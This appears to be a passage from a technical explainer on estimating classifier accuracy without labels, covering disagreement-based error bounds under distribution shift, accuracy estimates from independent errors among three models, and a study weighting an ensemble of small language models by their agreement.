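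Suppose a model has an ID error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of ID inputs and 25% of OOD inputs. The discrepancy is 22 points. With 5,000 examples from each distribution and a 1% chance of failure, the sampling allowance is 4.8 points, so the OOD error is at most about 32%.

This bound is tighter than that of Ben-David and colleagues because it concerns one model instead of every pair of classifiers in a class. The impossibility argument doesn't apply because the bound assumes that the true labelling is not worse for the model than every simple critic. As Rosenfeld and Garg note, this assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. Its advantage is that people can judge whether it is plausible.

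They tested the bound on 11 image datasets. The table covers models trained without the adversarial methods discussed below.

| Method | Average distance from the true error | Shifts where the true error was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic using features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using logits | 15.0 points | 99% |
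| Critic using logits, no sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 76% |

The threshold method's estimate is closer on average, but it usually overestimates accuracy. The critic's bound almost always holds, though it is often far too pessimistic. The bound is less reliable for models trained to make ID and OOD features indistinguishable, because no critic can then behave very differently on the two distributions, even though the true labels might. For these models, the critic using logits gave a valid bound on only 75% of shifts.

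Another weakness is how the critic is trained. Training can't directly maximise a count of disagreements, so Rosenfeld and Garg maximise a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that the critic that maximises this substitute need not have the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data, so the bound can be too low. Their own substitute doesn't have this flaw, and training with it gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

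*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, that the bound is too pessimistic. It lowers the bound by making the critic agree with the model on new inputs that resemble old ones. Marchant and colleagues show that the substitute it uses is also flawed.

Separate upper bounds for two models do not show which model is better. Comparing them would require a critic for the pair that searches for the plausible labelling that most favours model B over model A. If A still did better under that labelling, it would do better under every plausible labelling.

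### Accuracy from independent errors

Assumptions about the models can take the place of assumptions about the shift. Suppose three models work on a two-class task, each is right with the same probability p whichever class is true, and their errors are independent given the true label. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

If every pair agrees on 68% of inputs, the equation has two solutions, p = 80% and p = 20%. If we assume the models are better than chance, p must be 80%, so we know their accuracy without using any labels.

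With equal accuracies, one pair would have been enough. The third model matters when accuracies differ. Let u be twice a model's accuracy minus one, so that u is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a random guess. For two independent models, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of their values of u. Suppose we observe these agreement rates:

| Pair | Agreement rate | Product of the values of u |
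|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of A's value, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's value is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C. With only A and B, there would be one equation for two unknowns.

The impossibility argument fails once there is a third model. Suppose A is always right. B's accuracy would then be its agreement rate with A, 74%, and C's would be 66%. If their errors were independent, B and C would agree on 0.74 × 0.66 + 0.26 × 0.34 = 57.7% of inputs, but they agree on 62% of the unlabelled data, so under independence A cannot always be right. With only A and B, the data could not rule this out. Kumar and colleagues assume that a standard and a robust model are independent given the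 class, but even if that is true, the two models' agreement rate alone does not show which is more accurate.

Statisticians have extended this idea in several ways. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) also uses statistics on three classifiers at a time, and proves that the estimates converge to the true accuracies when the classifiers are independent. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints between tasks. For example, if two classifiers assign an object to categories that can't both apply, at least one of the classifiers is wrong. On four datasets, this paper's estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

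Independence is hard to guarantee. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that it may nearly hold for advisers who did not communicate, or for algorithms built on different principles. When it fails, agreement makes models look too accurate. Suppose three models are all wrong on the same 20% of inputs and independently right on 87.5% of the rest, so each has 70% accuracy. Each pair agrees on 82.5% of inputs, from which the formula for equal accuracies estimates each model's accuracy at 90%. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) allows groups of classifiers to share a hidden cause of error, but with this allowance, several sets of accuracies in general fit the same data.

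### A jury of language models

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) applied this method to language models in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*. They combined nine small models on 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice questions on science and everyday situations, with some school mathematics. They sampled eight answers per question from each model and assumed that each model has a fixed reliability, that errors are independent, and that all wrong answers are equally likely.

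Their algorithm starts with a guess for each model's reliability and computes the probability that each answer is correct. It then re-estimates the reliabilities from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. A model's weight is the logarithm of π × m / (1 − π), where π is its reliability and m is the number of possible incorrect answers. A model less reliable than chance gets a negative weight.

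| Method | Labels used for weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
| Equal-weight average of the sampled answers | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | – | 75.0% |
| Weighted average, reliabilities from labels | Yes | 76.2% |
| Weighted average, reliabilities from agreement | No | 76.9% |

The weights learned without labels scored 5.5 points higher than the equal-weight average. They also scored slightly higher than weights learned from labelled data, but that difference is not statistically significant once the variation from refitting both methods is included. Most of their lead over the best single model comes from the mathematics questions, where that model is weak.

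The resulting probabilities were very poorly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.991 at 76.9% accuracy and an ECE of 22.3 points. This is partly because the method counts eight samples from one model as eight pieces of evidence. Counting them as one lowered the average confidence to 0.917 and the ECE to 15.5 points, with almost the same accuracy. Shared errors probably explain much of the rest. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer over 40% of the time, which is 10 to 12 points more often than if their errors were independent. This was no less common for models from different families.

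An ensemble can have good weights but bad probabilities, just as a shared scale factor leaves its answers unchanged. The estimated reliabilities can also be wrong in absolute terms and still rank the models correctly, if the error is common to all the models. Rozza and colleagues tried two other estimators that use one answer per model and no labels. These overestimated every model's accuracy, by 14 and 10 points on average, yet the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracies was 0.97.

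In theory, three models are enough to determine their reliabilities from their agreement. Rozza and colleagues prove this for questions with three or more possible answers, even if all the models are worse than chance, as long as at least three are not exactly at chance. In practice, when the method counted each model's samples as one piece of evidence, it failed on 58 of the 84 possible groups of three, with an average accuracy of 15.8%. It had estimated that every model is usually wrong, and those estimates fitted the answers better than the true reliabilities did. Counting all eight samples prevented these failures, and the weighted average then beat the equal-weight one on 79% of the groups.

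The study drew its fitting and test questions from the same benchmark, so it does not test a distribution shift. Since the fit needs no labels, people could repeat it on data from a new distribution, where the old reliabilities may not hold. However, one reliability per model can't show which questions the model is good at. The best model overall was right on 76.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 57.5% of the mathematics questions, while another scored 38.3% and 74.2%. Fitting separate reliabilities for each task raised the accuracy from 76.9% to 77.3%.
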